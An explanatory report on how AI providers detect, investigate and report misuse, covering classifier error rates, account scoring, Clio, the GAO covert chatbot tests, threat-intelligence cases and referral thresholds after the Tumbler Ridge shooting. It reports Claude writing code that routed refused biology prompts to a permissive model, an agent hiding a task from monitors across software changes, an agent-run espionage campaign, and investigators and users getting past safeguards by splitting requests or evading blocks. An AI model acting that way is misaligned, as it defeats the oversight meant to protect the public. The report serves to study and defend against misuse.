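
A screening classifier examines a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its recall is 99%, so it flags 990 of the harmful conversations. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about a million harmless ones. A checking classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate then examines every flagged conversation.

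| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the screening classifier | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Also flagged by the checking classifier | About 940 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

About 10,900 conversations reach human reviewers, and about 940 of them are harmful. The other 60 harmful conversations do not reach them. If each review takes five minutes, the team needs about 910 hours, which is feasible for a large company. Without the checking classifier, it would need more than 80,000 hours.

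The calculation assumes that a harmless conversation flagged by the screening classifier is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be flagged by the checking classifier. That is optimistic, since a novelist's poisoning scene may well set off both. If the checking classifier wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would receive about 201,000 conversations, and fewer than one in 200 would involve real misuse. A provider should therefore measure the checking classifier's error rate on conversations that the screening classifier has already flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic could be much too low.

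There is some evidence on how to keep two detectors from making the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers. However, they measured this on jailbreak attempts, and the review team's problem is errors on harmless traffic.

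A provider can tolerate more errors in automatic refusals because they need no reviewer. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, a billion queries would produce 500,000 refusals. An honest user who is refused loses an answer, which is far less serious than losing an account or having a stranger read the conversation.

### Scoring whole accounts

A provider can get more from weak evidence by adding it up across each account. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of honest business letters and 3% of the fraud ring's. A single flag is almost no evidence of fraud. But over 1,000 letters, an honest account would collect about 10 flags and a fraudulent one about 30. If the provider reviews every account with 20 or more, it will catch about 98% of the fraudulent accounts and needlessly review about 0.3% of the honest ones.

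The calculation assumes that each letter is independent of the others, which is often untrue of letters from the same account. A debt collector or a crime novelist may set off the same classifier every day for a legitimate reason. Account scoring also requires the provider to keep scores and link them to an identity, and it works slowly because a new account has no history. Someone who makes one very dangerous request and leaves will barely affect the account's total.

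An account's pattern of activity can reveal more than its worst message. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. It concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does, and it extended its probes to cover such behaviour. The sample excludes anyone who escaped detection, so the most careful attackers may behave differently.

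### Grouping similar conversations

Account scoring assesses one customer at a time. To find coordinated use, a provider must compare conversations across customers, and no team could read enough of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) designed Anthropic's Clio system to find patterns in millions of conversations without staff reading them.

In Clio, a language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose lists are closest. A model gives each group a title and a description. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts then browse the remaining groups on a map.

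Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private data in the final output. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results back to accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read the conversations in a suspicious group. The promise that nobody reads conversations therefore applies to research with Clio on general use, but only partly to enforcement.

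In these safety runs, Anthropic found a network of accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude, which gets around sign-up checks because the provider vets only the reseller.

Clio also helped check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated.

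Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It might also miss the fraud ring. Because the summariser is instructed to omit private details, it could leave out the brokerage's name, and the ring's letters would then be placed in a large group of friendly business correspondence. An analyst who already suspected the brokerage would do better with a plain text search.

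*CLIOPATRA* (2026) questions the privacy of such summaries, examining how someone could extract private information from them. Tamkin and colleagues had already acknowledged that rich written descriptions make it difficult to give a formal guarantee, such as a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about one person. They relied on several imperfect layers of protection and on testing, which cannot rule out an attack nobody has tried. The newer systems described in the previous section, which compare related conversations inside the customer's own storage, avoid some of this risk by showing the provider much less.

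### Misuse split over accounts, sessions and providers

Account scoring works less well when a user splits activity across accounts. If the fraud ring spreads its 1,000 letters over twenty accounts, each sends 50 and can expect only one or two flags. Honest accounts average about one flag per 100 letters. If the provider reviewed every account with at least two flags, it would catch fewer than half of the ring's accounts and also review about 9% of honest accounts of the same size. It can combine the evidence from the ring's accounts only if it finds a link between them, such as a shared card, or if their conversations are similar enough to group.

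Splitting a task over sessions has a similar effect on any monitor that starts afresh each session. Giving the monitor a longer history does not necessarily solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent hid a task across a series of software changes. Monitors that received more history still missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicion caught it. A provider would have to store such a record between sessions, which a customer with zero data retention may have paid to avoid.

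A scam is even harder to detect when the ring splits the work across providers. If it writes its letters with one company's model, translates them with another's and builds its website with a third, each company sees only a fragment that looks like ordinary work. Better classifiers at one company won't show it what happened at the others. The companies would have to share account details or descriptions of the scam, and they would need some reason to start looking.

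### Why simple rules fail on dual-use requests

A dual-use request can serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose, depending on who makes it. Security staff write attack code to test their own systems, and they ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber requests are very similar to common defensive ones and somewhat similar to ordinary programming. A rule that blocked every prompt containing the word "exploit" would stop a hospital's security team but could miss an attacker who described the same flaw in other words.

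Using Clio, Anthropic found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging several groups of programming questions related to security or networks. Training a classifier on permitted examples as well as forbidden ones helps it distinguish between them more precisely. But when legitimate and malicious users send identical text, training on that text can't teach the classifier to tell them apart.

Context can settle some cases. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as FedScoop reports them, call for refusal when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable elsewhere. To apply such a rule, the provider needs reliable context, such as a verified employer or a long record of use. Even professional standing may not settle a case, since one of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed that two of the companies he had broken into had paid him legitimate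 rewards for reporting flaws.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards of four chatbots without telling their developers. It chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini because they were the most used platforms that April. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform received which scenario.

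All four platforms produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four named a location, two also proposed an exact date and time, and one proposed a season. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time.

GAO checked the material through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged the plans largely viable. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO did not test every instruction, for safety reasons, and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

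All the companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the results with what a person could find without AI, so GAO could not measure how much the chatbots had added. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but considered the question of speed outside its scope. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.

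OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from that of the investigators and their other sources. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so the complaint is fair. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. No outsider has verified that result, and replaying old requests does not show what an investigator could achieve by adapting to the new model.

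With one scenario per platform, a success shows that the platform's safeguards could fail at that time, but it does not give a failure rate. Safeguards that fail only one test in 20 could still fail the single test that was run. Four failures in four tests are stronger evidence about the platforms as a group. If each platform's safeguards failed one time in 20, investigators would get past all four in only one of every 160,000 sets of independent tests. It is therefore hard to believe that determined, skilled investigators would rarely get through. But the results cannot rank the companies, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms.

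The tests also provide some evidence about monitoring, though less. FedScoop reports that, according to Kevin Walsh of GAO, one company reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. An account that receives around a hundred refusals while asking about an attack ought to stand out in any system that scores whole accounts. Yet the only suspension that IBTimes UK describes came after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. GAO could see only its own side of the accounts, so it could not tell whether any reviewer had looked at them before the plans were complete.

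## Investigating a case, acting on it and publishing what was found

When a classifier or a tip flags an account, someone has to decide whether the user is doing harm, who else is involved and what the company should do. At Anthropic, the Threat Intelligence team does this work. Much of what outsiders know about such investigations comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (training a model on another company's answers without permission).

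### From a flag to a ban

Reviewers can't investigate every flag, so they need to rank them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic developed for cyber misuse. It adds together ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero for impact and therefore zero overall. Adding the ratings preserves the points for intent and for the model's help, which keeps the case visible. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

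A reviewer then has to look beyond the flagged message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model.

One of Anthropic's biology cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment. Such research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. The work might have helped vaccine designers, but it could also have made the virus more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so a reviewer could reasonably have closed the case. Anthropic investigated further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

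Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through US servers to get past the regional block and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero retention. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and they built a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic probably learned more about the platform from these developers than from the scientists who used it.

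Linking accounts in this way can mislead an investigator. In another biology case, an account's logins came through proxies (intermediate servers that hide a user's address) that it shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In a weapons case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group developing software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A shared address or employer is a good reason to examine an account, but it does not show what its user did.

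The next step is attribution, identifying the person or organisation behind the accounts. A company can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but it needs attribution to recognise the same people later and to tell the right authority. Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its attributions. For example, it has high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were behind one influence operation, but low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran a campaign to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. In the chikungunya case, it withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim the scientists intended harm.

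Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the chikungunya platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The bans therefore delayed the operator only briefly, and some of the most worrying requests probably moved to companies that may look less closely.

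Developers can respond to misuse in ways other than banning an account. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. If a criminal has stolen a customer's key, the customer needs a warning and a new key. After investigating suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, Anthropic banned their accounts and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. Investigators can often identify the companies targeted in such thefts from the stolen files. The target of a romance scam can be harder to identify because the chat may include only a first name.

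Providers also learn from investigations where their safeguards fail. Claude refused nine of ten requests from one Iranian user for openly malicious software, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into innocuous pieces across smaller sessions. After its weapons investigations, Anthropic released new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. But retraining may not help in every case. The biology classifier did little to stop two researchers who redesigned toxins, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. The same toxin research can lead to painkillers, so Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

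### Whether to watch or ban at once

Investigators sometimes have a reason to leave an account open, because banning one account in a network alerts its operators, who can then move to accounts the company has not yet found. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to attribute such accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove them together.

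Waiting can harm victims, though. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attacker went from a single stolen token (a credential that lets software log in) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an investigator who waited overnight would have been too late to prevent it. Early action can also stop a project before anyone uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The work was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operators had carried out the later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real people.

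The harm done by waiting depends largely on whether the model is still helping. Once the classifier had blocked the grant application, the provider could keep watching without helping the applicants, but every message that a model writes for a romance scam may reach a victim. A provider can reduce the need to watch by searching stored records. Suppose an analyst has connected six of the fraud ring's twenty accounts through a shared payment card. If the provider has kept the past month's letters, she can search them for the brokerage's name, find the other fourteen accounts and ban all twenty that afternoon. Under zero retention, she might have to let the letters continue while she looked for links in new traffic. That delay would harm the ring's victims, so she would need a good reason to think that a few more days would reveal the rest of the ring.

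### Two dating scams

In the chikungunya case, investigators could identify the activity but could not be sure of the intent. OpenAI faced almost the opposite problem with a scam it named "Date Bait". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist directed them to the messaging app Telegram. There, scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions".

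Some of the scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. The scammers also used it for office work, including daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this or establish how much the victims had lost. The scammers may have exaggerated to please their supervisors.

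Anthropic found a dating operation that was harder to recognise from its conversations. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps on which AI personas posed as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also used roughly one real person for every three personas, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that paying users believed they were talking to humans. A reviewer who read only one chat would probably have allowed it, because recognising the fraud required knowing how the studio advertised the apps and charged for them.

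The person using a model for a scam may also be a victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with authorities, but it could not determine which workers the gang had coerced. Bans protect the scam's targets but do not free coerced workers, so the authorities' response matters more in such a case than with a lone fraudster.

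### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is. Guru and colleagues looked for broader patterns in the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over a year. The team left out other accounts banned in that time because it lacked the detail to classify those users' methods.

For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the methods from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. The team recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

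Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that 67.3% of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, which corresponds to the 560 accounts that sought help with malware. Far fewer, 54 accounts or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

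The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is helping attackers do more advanced work, and a modest shift towards techniques used inside a network supports this interpretation. But they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers and includes a rating of how much the model contributed, so more capable models could push scores up even if the same people were asking for the same things. The team claims that the number of such attackers is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't establish that.

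The highest-scoring case was an espionage operation that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, the agent then ran the tools itself, chose its next steps and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

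GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues cite it to show that a count of techniques misses the danger of an agent that carries out many steps by itself. This claim is plausible, but it depends mostly on a close reading of a few cases. The statistics do not test it directly, because the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for an agent directing an attack. The finding about lateral movement has better statistical support, although it concerns only 54 accounts.

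### What the published cases leave out

In these reports, Anthropic and OpenAI describe the cases they caught without saying how many accounts their investigators examined, and they cannot know how many offenders they missed. So nobody can calculate from 832 accounts how common cyber misuse is. Anthropic comes closest to a systematic count in biology, where it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search would have missed scientists who hid their employer well.

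The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they don't show that most offenders are spies or weapons engineers. Anthropic also has its own interests in the selection. It uses the biology cases to argue for retaining data and vetting users, which it already does, and its distillation cases accuse competitors. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not immediately responded to the accusation that it had collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. These interests don't make the accusations false, but outsiders can't examine the account records behind them.

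Outsiders can sometimes check the parts of a case that took place outside the model. The surveillance system that Anthropic stopped at the pilot stage resembled a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described the same hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic later found in a Russian espionage case. The FBI publicly warned about a fake law-firm scam that appears in OpenAI's February report. Such evidence makes it more likely that the operations were real, but it doesn't show how much the model helped, whether the company could have acted sooner, or whether it banned innocent users.

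The reports contain little about that last question because they cover offenders, not mistaken bans. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun objected that companies are making judgments for a whole society without democratic oversight. An independent reviewer could address part of his objection by checking a random sample of bans to measure how often the company was wrong.

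A developer also can't see what people do after they stop using its model. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* adds that the reports described a wider programme with activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic concedes that banning the consultant did not affect it.

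### Sharing what investigators learn

A developer can see more of an operation if others share what they know. Developers commonly exchange indicators, details that help others recognise the same operation, such as a web domain, an internet address or the name of a phone app. They may also describe a behavioural signature, such as a program that always requests fake headlines in batches of 15. Behavioural signatures may stay useful for longer, because an offender can replace a domain in minutes but needs more effort to change a working routine.

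Several investigations began with tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about offenders who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. A lead from WhatsApp began OpenAI's July scam case. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

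Sharing information matters most when offenders use several companies' services. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details that concerned their models, and it sent Apple and Google evidence of how the apps had evaded app store checks. In the fraud ring case, three providers could use the brokerage's web address to search for the same scam without exchanging any letters.

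The main AI companies have a formal way to share some of what they find through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. But resellers, small hosting providers and most Chinese developers are outside the Forum, and a banned user can go to any of them. The agreement also gives outsiders no way to check how quickly members share information or what they hold back.

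Companies have other reasons to share cautiously. Privacy law may restrict what they can pass on about a user, and competition law makes rivals careful about exchanging business information. An indicator can also be wrong or out of date. If one company circulates the address of a proxy that hundreds of people use, the others may suspend users who have nothing to do with the case, so each company has to check a tip against its own records.

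Anthropic and OpenAI also send findings to governments, voluntarily in most of the cases they publish. Governments can seize servers and trace money, which developers can't. But scammers may be in Cambodia, their victims in Indonesia and the developer in California, so the authority that receives the report may have no power over anyone involved.

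## Deciding when to tell the police

A report about a fraud network can usually wait a day while analysts check it. A developer has less time when a user writes about killing people. People may die if it says nothing, but if it reports someone who was only writing a story, armed police may arrive at that person's door. OpenAI faced this decision over a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

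### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a teenager's account for scenarios involving gun violence. Staff then reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the authorities.

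The user moved to a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on chat records its reporter reviewed, describes months of further conversations about firearms, explosives and mass shootings. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect this one.

On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed two members of her family at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. This date and the toll of nine, including the shooter, come from *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The police had overstated the toll on the first day because they mistakenly believed a wounded victim had died. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a commentary from a University of Minnesota law journal, instead gives 12 February and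 eight deaths.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and the Journal revealed the earlier ban about ten days later. Canadian ministers then summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She said the company had found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. She also said OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible "several months ago", on the advice of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

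Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date it relaxed its criteria for telling the police. The date matters because, if the change came before 10 February, as the letter implies, the June account met the new criteria before the attack. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps flagged records, so the chats may still have been available, but nobody referred them. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A provider that lowers its threshold should reassess its flagged messages at once, starting with any accounts its own staff had wanted to report.

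### Three thresholds applied to June 2025

It is fair to judge OpenAI's decision only by what the company knew in June 2025, and it has not published the chats. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) repeats a Mother Jones report, based on undisclosed sources, that the user had asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall. The Government of British Columbia (2026) calls the flagged messages "explicit, flagged threats", whereas OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. No published account says that by June the user had mentioned a date or a weapon she owned. The conversations about weapons for which Mother Jones gives dates began in September, on the account OpenAI had not found.

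A threshold of credible and imminent danger requires a reviewer to believe that the user may really act and will do so soon. On the published facts, this threshold did not require a referral, so OpenAI probably followed its own rule. But the company has worded that rule in two ways. Its spokesperson told the Journal that it required a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm, while O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent *planning*. Someone can pose a risk without typing out a plan, so a reviewer who looks for a plan will refer fewer people.

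If the threshold is credible danger, whether or not it is imminent, the reviewer no longer has to judge when the user might act but must still decide whether the user is serious. The choice of a real mall is weak evidence of intent, since novelists also use real places. OpenAI's staff were divided, which suggests a close case. This threshold would probably have required a referral. OpenAI's present rule lies between these two thresholds, because O'Leary still writes of "potential risk of imminent violence" but no longer expects the user to reveal the timing.

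If the threshold had been any description of violence, staff would have had to refer the case to the police as soon as a reviewer confirmed the flag, with nothing to debate. That threshold is the easiest to apply, but it would also send the police a huge number of crime novels, game scenes and angry jokes.

The table applies the three thresholds to the banned account and, for comparison, to three other cases. The novelist and the man threatening his former partner are invented.

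| Conversation | Credible and imminent danger | Credible danger, at any time | Any described violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account banned in June 2025 | No referral | Probably refer | Refer |
| The second account, as Mother Jones describes it | Uncertain, since no date is known | Refer | Refer |
| A novelist drafts a school shooting | No referral | No referral | Refer |
| A man writes that he is outside his former partner's home and will kill her tonight | Refer | Refer | Refer |

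Credible danger at any time seems the best of the three thresholds. The attack came eight months after the ban, and requiring danger to be imminent excludes the cases in which the authorities have time for a gentler response than an armed one, such as a visit from a mental health team or a check on guns in the home. The table also suggests that OpenAI's failure to find the second account may have mattered more than its threshold. If it had linked the two accounts, its reviewers would have seen that a user they had already banned for violent scenarios was asking about real weapons.

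Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized firearms from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned to get them back.

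### What US law allows in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act, part of the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, generally forbids providers to give the government the contents of users' communications. An emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose them if it believes in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious physical harm and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". Van Dort assumes that the Act covers chatbot providers and notes that OpenAI's disclosure policy closely follows this exception.

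The exception depends on what the provider honestly believes, so a company that reports a danger in good faith does not break the rule even if the danger turns out not to be real. But the exception only permits disclosure, and no US law requires a provider to report a credible threat of violence. Canada's federal privacy law also allows emergency disclosures without requiring them. Van Dort therefore concludes that OpenAI's silence in June 2025 did not break Canadian law and would not have broken US law if the events had happened in the US.

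The Act does not require the danger to be imminent, although "without delay" implies urgency. A reviewer who thinks an attack is likely, but doesn't know when, can reasonably argue that each day of waiting adds to the risk. A company's lawyers might still hesitate if the user seems to be months from acting. Congress would have to change the law before a company could report every description of violence. The exception would not cover most of those reports, because the company could not honestly believe that a novelist's draft was an emergency. The exception also does not cover the fraud ring, since losing one's savings is not a physical injury. To report the ring's letters voluntarily, a developer would need another exception, such as the one for protecting its own rights and property.

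### Whether Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act reaches chatbots

EU law requires some companies to report threats. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information users provide, at their request. The operator must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It doesn't have to search for such information, because Article 8 of the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor.

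Article 18 does not mention chatbots, and whether it applies to them is unsettled. A developer's own app stores conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. But a chatbot's main function is to write answers, and a developer could argue that storage is incidental. The argument for coverage is strongest for a consumer app with saved history and weakest for an API customer with zero data retention. A developer with European users would be wise to assume that the duty applies to its consumer app.

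Article 18 would have mattered if OpenAI had flagged the same chats from a user in France. It applies when a company suspects that a crime is likely and does not mention imminence, so its threshold is close to a credible danger, whether or not that danger is immediate. OpenAI might have argued that it suspected nothing, but that would have been hard to maintain when its own employees were urging it to call the police.

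### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would place duties on social media and chatbot services and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. It followed public anger over Tumbler Ridge. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, said OpenAI had "made an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

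According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), chatbot services would have to disclose the thresholds they use for reporting a crisis, for example one in which a user means to commit self-harm or hurt another person. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* adds that they would have to implement emergency measures in these situations. Neither summary mentions a duty to report a user to the police. As described, the bill would require each company to disclose its threshold but let the company choose it, so OpenAI could have complied by publishing the threshold it used in June 2025.

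The regulator might narrow that choice. Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms* explains that the Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement. The Commission could also seek penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though a company could defend itself by showing due diligence. Following the guidance would presumably help show due diligence, so even non-binding guidance could lead companies to adopt more similar thresholds for contacting police.

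The bill would apply only to services with more than a certain number of users, a threshold the government has not yet set. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds that ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet four of the five parts of the bill's definition of a chatbot service. The fifth is whether people could use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Osler expects the law to cover general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions, but probably not a company's internal assistant.

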